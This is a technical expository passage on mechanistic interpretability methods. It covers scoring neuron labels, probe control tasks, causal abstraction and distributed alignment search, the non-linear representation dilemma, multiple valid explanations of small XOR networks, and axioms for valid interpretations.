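The test also needs contrast cases, which are inputs that the label excludes but a careless tester might not try. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

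| Label | Share of firing pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that make the unit fire | Pictures that do both, as a share of those that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common test is to show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. This measures only the share of those examples that fit the label, so if they are all pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad. Only five reliably gave the altered labels lower scores.

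Harder contrast cases make for a better test of a label. For a unit labelled "pedestrian", they might include cyclists, statues and empty crossings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one.

A score means little without a baseline, such as the score from an untrained network or from a scorer that never reads the label. Chen examined the fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. The site had trimmed most of the firing passages so that the word with the strongest response was in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the marks included the middle word gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over firing and non-firing passages, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

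The rule's accuracy of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct from the program's code. Placing the marks in non-firing passages at random lowered it to 0.880. There was no sign that the language models had used the marks' positions, though few examples could have revealed it. The models may have earned their scores by reading the passages without using those positions, but the level of the scores doesn't prove it. Shuffling the labels is more informative. In a simulation test on passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels.

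Finally, the tester has to predict what an intervention will do before trying it. The label "pedestrians" only describes what makes the unit fire, so the tester has to add a prediction, for example, that raising the unit's value on an empty road will make the car brake. Making the same intervention on other units with similar levels of activity would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

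If a label passes all these tests, the tester knows what the unit responds to and what it does, but not whether the unit is *correct* in the sense used for named modules. The module `find[dogs]` is wrong when it misses a dog, because its designers gave it the job of finding dogs. But when the neuron labelled "days of the week" ignores "Thursday", the obvious conclusion is that the label is wrong, since nobody gave the neuron that job and a narrower label would remove the error without changing the network.

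Post hoc labels differ from human annotations and fixed rules mainly because the target concept comes from the unit's own behaviour. If a unit labelled "Thursdays" fails the test, the failure counts against the description. To count it against the network, somebody needs a separate reason why the unit ought to respond to Thursdays, such as a specification or a theory of what internal states represent. The reading rule can be just as strict as in the other cases, since the tester only has to check whether one number exceeds a threshold. The same procedure also works on any system whose parts one can inspect, including an untrained one.

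### How often researchers run such tests

Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists ten studies that score labels by simulation and three that use intervention or steering (changing a feature to shift the model's output). They conclude that most automated measures remain correlational. The survey sorts tests into five families, none of which is comparison with an untrained network.

It is easier to separate the data used to write labels from the data used to test them, and some recent work does this carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes the two sets of passages from different articles. It also uses two language models from different companies, each of which writes labels and tests the other's. This makes it less likely that a label scores well only because the models that wrote and tested it share biases, although they may still share some.

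The labels that people look up can be much worse than published averages suggest. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inspected 200 random features of an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 27B by hand, along with their labels on Neuronpedia. For 155 features, it found no coherent pattern in the examples that activated them most strongly. Of the other 45, it judged 23 labels accurate and 22 inaccurate, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. This was a single large autoencoder with about 262,000 features, and good labels were more common among its lower-numbered features, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

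## Fitted maps that match an algorithm to an untrained network

A threshold is enough to read a single unit, but networks spread many quantities over hundreds of units. To read one of these, a researcher has to fit a map from activations to values. A flexible map can find variables that a simple one would miss, but it can also compute variables that the network does not, as the rule "add the first two numbers" did for the module that only copied its inputs.

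### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers first debated this problem in work on probes. Suppose a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The activations may distinguish verbs from nouns, or they may only identify the word, in which case the probe could have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. Its accuracy could be the same either way.

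In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring separately how much a probe memorises. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the text to match, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. No language model could have learned these tags, so they credited any success on them to the probe alone. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second is better evidence about the activations, although it is slightly less accurate. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

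Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using control tasks. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the word list and guess the most common tag for new words. So the control tests memory, but a probe might do the real task in some other way. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. A complicated probe adds to this number.

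Random tags may not isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracted parts of speech by prompting a language model. The method also got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though another of the paper's tests had found the opposite. Activations that identify each word also make random tags easier to learn, so accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe.

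Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one from random part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability, presents selectivity as a standard baseline. A control aimed at a particular shortcut tends to be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning could be transplanted successfully. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To rule this out, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average for the two models.

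But even a probe that passes every control can't tell a value the network uses from one in a spare cell.

### Swapping part of one run into another

*Causal abstraction* adds an intervention to the translation. The researcher hypothesises an algorithm and pairs each of its variables with part of the network's state. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally defines this pairing, called an alignment. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of network variables and a function that converts the group's values into a value of that variable. Any leftover network variables go in a separate group. The algorithm describes the network if changing a group has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

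A common test case is the task (x1=x2)=(x3=x4), where the answer is "yes" if the two values are equal in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the two results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task, in which every input is 0 or 1. Its first four units hold

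$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

The first two units are equal only when the first pair matches, and the last two only when the second pair does. Later layers should answer "no" when exactly one pair is mismatched. To test whether the first two units play the part of "the first pair matches", a researcher copies their values from one run into another:

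| Run | Inputs | First four units | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | match | mismatch | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | mismatch | match | no |
| Base with the source's first two units | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | mismatch | mismatch | yes |

This is an *interchange intervention*. The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap because both stored results are now "mismatch", and the network gives that answer. Both inputs produce "no" on their own, so a network that carried over one of those answers would fail this test. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, as in the tests of GPT-4's labels.

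A researcher can write the algorithm without seeing the network, so the target concept doesn't come from the network's activity. Whether the test is circular depends on the reading rule.

### Training the map

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in units of its own. Suppose one unit holds (p−q)/√2 and another holds (p+q)/√2. Overwriting either unit changes both p and q, but turning the axes by 45 degrees separates them. An alignment map φ does this for a whole layer. It turns the hidden state h into an equal number of new coordinates, and it has to be reversible. A swap then takes four steps:

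1. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and record the hidden states.
2. Apply φ to both.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, put the result back into the network, and let it finish.

The usual way to find φ is *distributed alignment search*. The researcher decides which coordinates belong to which variable and trains φ by gradient descent, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The training minimises

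$$-\sum \log p^{\phi}(y_A \mid \text{base},\ \text{swap}),$$

where $y_A$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap and p the probability that the network then gives to that answer. As Geiger and colleagues recount, earlier work found no groups of neurons that matched the variables in a network trained on the equality task, but a rotation of the axes was enough to reveal them.

Training rewards any φ that gets the network to produce the algorithm's answer, whether φ finds a variable that the network uses or performs the missing computation itself.

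### Why a perfect map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test can hardly fail if φ is unrestricted. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some reversible φ makes every permitted swap produce the result the algorithm predicts. Permitted swaps use only values that arise from some input or from other permitted swaps.

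| Assumption | What it requires | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could put all possible inputs in a numbered list, even an endless one | True of text and digital images |
| Injectivity | Different inputs give different states at every layer | Almost certain for randomly initialised transformers (the usual design for language models), if numbers have unlimited precision |
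| Surjectivity | At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
| Matching order | Each variable can have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one left over in every layer | Likely for a large network and a modest algorithm |
| Solved task | Without swaps, the network answers every input correctly | At best, true of a well-trained network |

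The proof builds φ one layer at a time, starting with the states that occur without a swap at that layer. There are only countably many of these, and a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give every state its own serial number in each coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the entire state, which determines the value that the algorithm's variable should have. The coordinate for "the first pair matches" need not reflect any comparison that the network made, because it holds a serial number and the function that looks the number up does the comparison.

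A swap combines serial numbers from different runs. In the example above, the first-pair coordinate would hold the source's number and the other coordinates the base's. No input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused state. The algorithm would answer "yes" for this combination, so in the proof φ⁻¹ sends it to an unused state that the network already turns into "yes". The third assumption guarantees one such state. Small changes to that state don't alter the answer, so there are uncountably many, enough for every combination that could arise.

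The network provides a distinct state for each input and states that lead to each answer, while φ carries out the algorithm. The same circularity arises when a reading rule does the module's addition, but here φ can also perform every later step.

In the theorem, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. The test therefore could not distinguish network versions of the Adder and the Distributor, since each would match "add, then multiply" perfectly under some map.

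### What happened in practice

Even if a map exists, it may be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The identity map uses the neurons as they are. The linear map rotates or reflects the axes. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers or widening them.

The network for the equality task had three layers of 16 units, and each of x1 to x4 was a list of four numbers. After training, it answered over 99% of the questions correctly. Scores for the algorithm that compares both pairs were nearly perfect at every layer with the non-linear map, but dropped substantially at the third layer when φ was linear. A researcher who used only the linear map might conclude that the comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights,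 where guessing would give about 50%.

Their second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched the randomly initialised models perfectly at every size. It also matched the two smaller models after training, though less well than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training eventually pushes the states of such small models closer together, so that φ can't extract the necessary information.

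The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

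The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results for untrained networks. An alignment map can't make an untrained network meet this assumption, because without a swap, φ⁻¹ just undoes φ and the network's answers don't change. Every swap test for the equality task involved at least one swap, so the tests left out the case without swaps. A network can therefore perform at chance in that case and still score well, even though the algorithm fails to describe it under the formal definition. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the swap score, as Sutter and colleagues do, exposes this failure, but it doesn't help with a trained network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

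For that case, they trained networks whose algorithm they knew. The task is to decide whether x3=x4 holds along with at least one of x1=x2 and x5=x6. One algorithm stores the results of two "and" operations and joins them with "or". The other stores whether x3=x4 and the result of the "or". They trained each network to store one algorithm's variables in chosen units of its second layer.

| Network trained to use | Linear map, "and" results stored | Linear map, "or" result stored |
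|---|---|---|
| Two "and" results | perfect | about 0.75 |
| One "or" result | about 0.65 | perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm for both networks. With the non-linear map, the difference between the algorithms almost vanished for the first network and vanished entirely for the second. This is the clearest evidence that a powerful map can hide a real difference in method. The evidence that linear maps can identify the right algorithm is weaker, because training had put the variables exactly where even the identity map could recover them. A network not trained this way might store them in some other form.

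Even powerful maps sometimes fail. A third algorithm for the equality task, "identity of first argument", keeps a copy of x1 as its intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. From the theorem, we would expect a perfect map for it, but all three kinds of map stayed near 50%. The non-linear map scored over 99% on its own training data when trained on only 1,000 swaps, but stayed below 55% when trained on 1.28 million.

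The network hadn't discarded x1. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million, in any of ten repetitions. But the hidden states of inputs that agreed on both comparisons could be very close together. At the third layer, the smallest distance between two such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one comparison. A map would have to magnify these tiny differences to recover x1, and their map was probably too small to do that.

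So the success of a map of limited size does depend on what the network has learned. But a low score is hard to interpret, since the problem may be in the map. Of five Pythia models trained from different random starts, one learned the sentence task but still matched the algorithm poorly, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough. For one untrained model, the map's error barely changed between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then suddenly fell, so they would have reported a failure if they had stopped at 5,000.

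### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone fitted maps to neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that on a simple view of computation, ordinary physical objects implement any computation. Suppose a rock warms up over a morning, passing through states r1, r2, r3 and r4, and a program passes through states A, B, A and B. If we map r1 and r3 to A, and r2 and r4 to B, then on this view the rock has run the program.

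One objection is that this pairing covers only what the rock did on one morning, not what it would have done in other circumstances. In a 1996 paper that asks whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton, David Chalmers set stricter conditions. As Geiger and colleagues explain, he describes a computation's state as a list of components rather than a single item. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror those in the computation.

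Causal abstraction has similar requirements, since swaps test what would happen if a value were different and each variable has its own coordinates. The theorem shows that these requirements don't rule out trivial matches if the analyst may choose the coordinates. Chalmers's account requires *suitable* parts, but an unrestricted φ lets almost anything count as a part. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

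The theorem is stronger because the match survives causal tests, but it covers far fewer systems. It excludes a rock, for example, which doesn't take in sentences and return the right names. The theorem requires a system that already gives the right answers, keeps its inputs distinct and can produce every output, and an algorithm that solves the same task. It leaves open which steps the system goes through, which is the only part in dispute when a claim is about an intermediate step.

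Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion but still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if some translation makes the causal match exact, and such a match gives the researcher control over the system, at least in principle. The theorem shows that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

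They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task that stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair matches. One can work that out from the two stored values, because the answer agrees with the second pair's status when the first pair matches and reverses it otherwise. A reversible recoding therefore turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. But to set "the first pair matches" to false while leaving the second pair alone, a researcher has to replace the rule that produces the final answer, because overwriting a stored value isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation in their minimal sense, though they grant that one might not want to explain the circuit's success that way.

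This defence separates two claims that are easy to conflate when a score is high. But if a system can implement an algorithm without performing its steps in any ordinary sense, implementation can't establish that the steps occur, let alone that they are correct. The guarantee of control is also less impressive for the theorem's own map, which controls the network by finding a state that already leads to the wanted answer, and finding that state requires knowing the answer first.

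Geiger and colleagues also play down the practical danger because even reversible neural networks failed to learn the required maps, but that is true only of "identity of first argument". For the other algorithms, reversible networks learned maps that worked almost perfectly, including for untrained language models.

### Limits on the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. The usual reason is that a later layer can easily use information in linear form, since it begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form, but some smaller networks have such variables. For example, some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, so one line holds the same symbol at several positions.

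*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also err in the other direction, finding features that imitate the hypothesised variable by linking parts of the network that have no causal connection in its normal operation. In one test, a fairly flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

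The linear restriction has the advantage that a tester can adopt it before seeing which algorithm fits, but the test's result depends on how the system stores its values. A tester could re-encode one layer's states with a reversible non-linear function and have the next layer undo the encoding before it does anything else. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains how an exact match with an algorithm carries over to a model re-encoded in this way. The linear test could still pass the original network and fail the re-encoded copy. Evidence about how a particular family of networks usually encodes information can justify the restriction for that family, but it won't transfer to a system built differently.

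Penalizing maps for complexity avoids a sharp cutoff. The 410-million-parameter model needed a large map before training and a much smaller one afterwards, and this drop seems to reflect something the model learned. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. If a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, causal abstraction doesn't determine which is the better account of the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled this trade-off either. A tester can fix a penalty in advance and apply it to every system, but what counts as a simple map depends on the language used to describe maps. For example, a reversible neural network might need many layers to express a rule that takes one line of code.

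The demand for generalisation has the best independent justification. A specification gives the right value for every input, so a reading rule that works only on familiar inputs isn't enough to establish that any system agrees with it. Requiring generalisation also rules out the map in the proof, which is an enormous lookup table. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the training data but let the same names appear in both. When they used separate sets of names, even non-linear maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

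That result is encouraging, but the equality task shows that generalisation isn't enough. Its inputs are lists of random decimals, so the test swaps almost never reuse a value from training, yet the untrained network scored over 80%. A map can learn a general method for comparing two lists of numbers and apply it to new ones, much as the copying module's reading rule could add any numbers. A stricter test would be whether the map can predict something that wasn't used to train it. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

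To address the remaining gap, the tester can use a random baseline, which means fitting the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to an untrained copy of the network and giving credit only for the difference in scores. Any work that the map can do by itself should then appear in both scores. In the sentence task with familiar names, the eight-layer map scores almost perfectly on the 410-million-parameter model both before and after training, so the difference is close to zero. The map is too powerful for this test to reveal whether the trained model has the variable. With a one- or two-layer map, or with new names, the trained model does better than the untrained one. The baseline needs no theory of how networks encode information, and it works for any system that has an untrained version, which excludes hand-built circuits. As with automatic labels, the result may also depend on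 which parts of the network the tester randomises.

A tester can combine these restrictions by choosing the strongest kind of map that still fails on untrained networks, then requiring it to work on new kinds of input. Nobody has shown that this always picks out the right algorithm, but it sets the reading rule without relying on the explanation under test, and the explanation can still fail.

### When the network makes a mistake

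Even a well-chosen map measures how faithfully an algorithm describes a network, not whether the network's intermediate values are correct. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match, and so gives the wrong answer. A rival algorithm that includes this exception would describe the network perfectly, and swap scores would favour it. Under the rival algorithm, the network's intermediate value for that pair is correct, although it seems natural to call it an error.

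Calling the step wrong requires a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that that algorithm may be simpler, or that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. A specification written in advance provides a more direct reason, because it defines the pair as not matching, whatever the network does with it.

The tester must also prevent φ from hiding the mistake. If the training data include the troublesome pair, a flexible map can learn to read it as a mismatch, and the intermediate step will look correct even though the final answer is wrong. One precaution is to fit φ only on other pairs, under limits set beforehand, and then use it to read the troublesome one. If the reading is "match", the intermediate value is incorrect. If it is "mismatch", either the error arises at a later step or φ has corrected it, and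 the tester would need further swaps to find out which.

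## Small networks with several equally valid explanations

A strict limit on the map makes an explanation harder to fit, but more than one explanation may still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such cases in networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every candidate explanation. Their maps only sort activations into ranges that stand for 0 or 1, so the problem they found doesn't depend on the elaborate maps behind Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

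### Searching for every explanation

Their main example is a network trained on "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They explained it with the two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and it passes if it still gives the right answer on every input after everything else is removed. The researcher then assigns each neuron in the circuit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose output fits the neuron's activation on every input.

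The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction. Here the algorithm is a logical formula for XOR. A proposed location for its intermediate values passes if every interchange intervention there has the predicted effect.

| What they searched for | How many passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
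| Algorithms | both of the two they tried |
| Locations for those two algorithms | 159 |

The network passed every swap for both algorithms, even though no renaming turns one algorithm's intermediate steps into the other's. One algorithm computes "not both" and "at least one" and requires both to be true. The other computes "only the first input" and "only the second input" and requires either to be true. The first pair has the same values for the inputs 0,1 and 1,0, so it doesn't show which input was 1. The second pair does show this, but has the same values for 0,0 and 1,1.

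Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location. The counts fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, but only up to four gates. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

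They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each followed by three of 3 neurons each. The narrow final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier part. This shows that a larger network can also have many valid circuits, but they counted circuits only in its tiny final part.

### Two meanings for one neuron

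A single circuit in another XOR network has 24 interpretations. The first hidden layer has two neurons, P and Q. In reading A, P means "not both inputs are 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". Reading B switches the two meanings. Both readings are possible because each neuron has three levels of activation, and the readings put the boundary between 0 and 1 in different places.

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | P and Q in reading A | P and Q in reading B | Output |
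|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0,1 or 1,0 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1,1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In reading A, the boundary for P is −0.003 and the boundary for Q is 0.693. In reading B, they are 0.321 and 0.230. Under reading A, a neuron in the next layer computes "if P, then Q", which is false only for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0). The output neuron negates this, which gives XOR. Under reading B, the same neuron computes "if Q, then P", and the rest is identical. Both readings fit the activations and give the right answer on every input.

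Of the 24 interpretations, only six differ in the values they give the neurons on actual inputs. The others differ only in what a gate would do with a combination that never occurs, such as "neither" being true while "not both" is false.

Readings A and B imply different results if a researcher copies P's activation from a run on 0,0 into a run on 0,1. In reading A, "not both" is true in both runs, so the output should stay at 1. In reading B, "neither" changes from false to true, so the output should fall to 0. At least one reading must fail this test, but checking gates against activations doesn't involve any swaps. Swaps would rule out some readings, though in the first network two different algorithms passed them all.

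### Why this matters for correctness

If two incompatible descriptions of a module both satisfy a criterion, the criterion hasn't determined what the module computes, so it can't determine whether the module computes it correctly. For the inputs 0,1, P should be 1 if it is supposed to compute "not both" and 0 if it is supposed to compute "neither". Its activation counts as 1 with reading A's boundary and as 0 with reading B's, so P is correct under both readings. Because the search chose the concept and the boundary together to fit the activations, P could not have been wrong.

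But a module can be correct without having a unique explanation. A thermometer can correctly indicate both that water is above freezing and that it is below boiling. If we specify in advance that P should report "not both", with the boundary at −0.003, then P meets that specification, and it could have failed to. It also meets the specification for "neither" with the other boundary. The tester can't cite P's good fit with "not both" as evidence that P's function is to report "not both".

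Part of the ambiguity also comes from the descriptions available to the search. The search allowed each neuron only two values, but P has three levels, which track how many of the inputs are 1. "P counts the 1s" describes P better than either reading, but the search didn't include any description of that kind.

### Three ways to respond

One pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, without requiring that it be the only one. Méloux and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who replied to a warning by Makelov and colleagues about misleading interventions. Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that explanations found by distributed alignment search still predict the network's behaviour and let people manipulate it.

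*Position* objects that success on a test supports a wider claim only if the test rules out rival explanations that would fail elsewhere. It cites edits to language models that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. The objection also applies to P. Both readings predict the network's answers perfectly, but someone who used the wrong one to control the network would get the opposite of the intended output. The pragmatic view can handle this by requiring more varied tests of control, but this brings it much closer to the second response, which adds requirements until one explanation is left.

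Requiring simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal reasons for leaving anything out. They also suggest testing each explanation by several criteria, but they doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

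The remaining option is to claim only what all the passing explanations share. For the network with P and Q, the search that started from algorithms found four formulas in a total of twelve locations. If a neuron has a role in several of these twelve, it has the same role in each, apart from negation. One neuron in the first hidden layer always encodes whether both inputs are 1, and the other two encode whether at least one is. Two neurons in the second hidden layer encode whether the inputs differ. The twelve differ mostly in which of two similar neurons they use, so a researcher could report the common roles with some confidence.

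In the first network, the two algorithms have much less in common. They may share only the fact that the network computes XOR, which was already clear from its outputs. Claiming only what the algorithms share is safe, but it can leave almost nothing to say about an intermediate step.

### Four axioms for a valid interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues offer the most detailed set of added requirements. As before, t is the network, h is the explanatory program, and $\alpha_i$ translates the network's state after step i into the program's vocabulary. A second function, $\gamma_i$, translates a value in the program back into activations. The parts of the network before and after step i are $t_{<i}$ and $t_{>i}$. Each axiom is an equation that should hold on all but a small share ε of inputs.

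| Axiom | Equation | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | A program that drifts away from the network's states as it runs |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))$ | A wrong description of one step |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | A series of steps that leaves out something the rest of the network needs |
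| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))))$ | One step that leaves out something the rest of the network needs |

The Distributor with a spare cell shows why equivalence isn't enough. The program "add, then multiply" satisfies both equivalence axioms because α can read a+b from the spare cell. If γ may only write a+b into that cell, the program fails the replaceability axioms because the network's last step uses the two products. But an unrestricted γ could write (a+b)×c in place of one product and 0 in place of the other, and the program would pass them.

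Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x2", and up to five variables. A formula can be true if some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies every clause. The transformer correctly classified 99.76% of test formulas.

Their program has three steps. The network's first block collects the clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons check the formula against particular assignments out of the 32 possible. The output is "yes" if any of these neurons is active enough. The middle step has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron fires if the formula is true under any assignment on a short list. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. For example, one neuron fires if a certain assignment satisfies the formula and two others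 don't.

They ran the network and the program on test formulas and counted how often each equation failed. The figures are upper limits from a 95% confidence interval.

| Axiom | After collecting clauses | After the middle step, simple version | After the middle step, detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Component equivalence | under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
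| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The detailed version more accurately describes which neurons fire, but it preserves the network's answers less well than the simple version does. A researcher who compared only the answers would therefore choose the simple version, even though it describes the intermediate step less accurately. Even the detailed version gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on nearly a fifth of formulas.

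To test whether the prefix axioms were needed, they damaged the program by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The component errors for the two later steps stayed the same, because those checks start each step from the network's own state. The prefix errors for the detailed version rose from 18.2% to 21.2% after the middle step and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the output.

The results also depend on the translations. The first step scores nearly perfectly when the order of the two parts of a clause is ignored, as order doesn't affect whether the clause is true. When order counts, the error is 85%. In the middle step, α treats an activation above 0.5 as firing, but γ writes a value of 2. Without this higher value, replacing the first two steps changes the network's answer on 25% of formulas for the detailed version and 13% for the simple one.

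A second case, the circle method for addition modulo 113, is even more sensitive to how states are compared. The published explanation matched perfectly when the researchers treated two states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they rounded the program's values to one decimal place, its middle step failed on every input. They acknowledge that ignoring differences with no later effect also weakens the check on internal steps.

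### Do the axioms exclude the rival explanations?

Nobody seems to have applied the axioms to the XOR networks, but the circuit with P and Q is small enough to check by hand. Readings A and B both satisfy the equivalence axioms, since each gate fits the activations on every input. They can also satisfy the replaceability axioms. Each reading has one pair of values for 0,0, another for 0,1 and 1,0, and a third for 1,1. If γ maps each pair to the activations that P and Q normally have on those inputs, the circuit gives the right answer. With this γ, both readings satisfy all four axioms.

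The result might change if γ had to translate each neuron separately. In reading A, P has the value 1 for both 0,0 and 0,1, so γ would have to assign both the same activation, although P's real activations differ. Whether the circuit's answers stayed the same would depend on its weights. Palumbo and colleagues give a version of the axioms for separate parts of a network, but they applied only the step-by-step version to their own networks.

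In a related case, a network stores 1/x, but under a rival explanation it stores x. If α and γ can take reciprocals, both explanations pass. If only linear translations are allowed, the rival fails because no straight line fits three points on the curve 1/x. This restriction doesn't help choose between readings A and B, since each needs just one boundary per neuron and neither is simpler.

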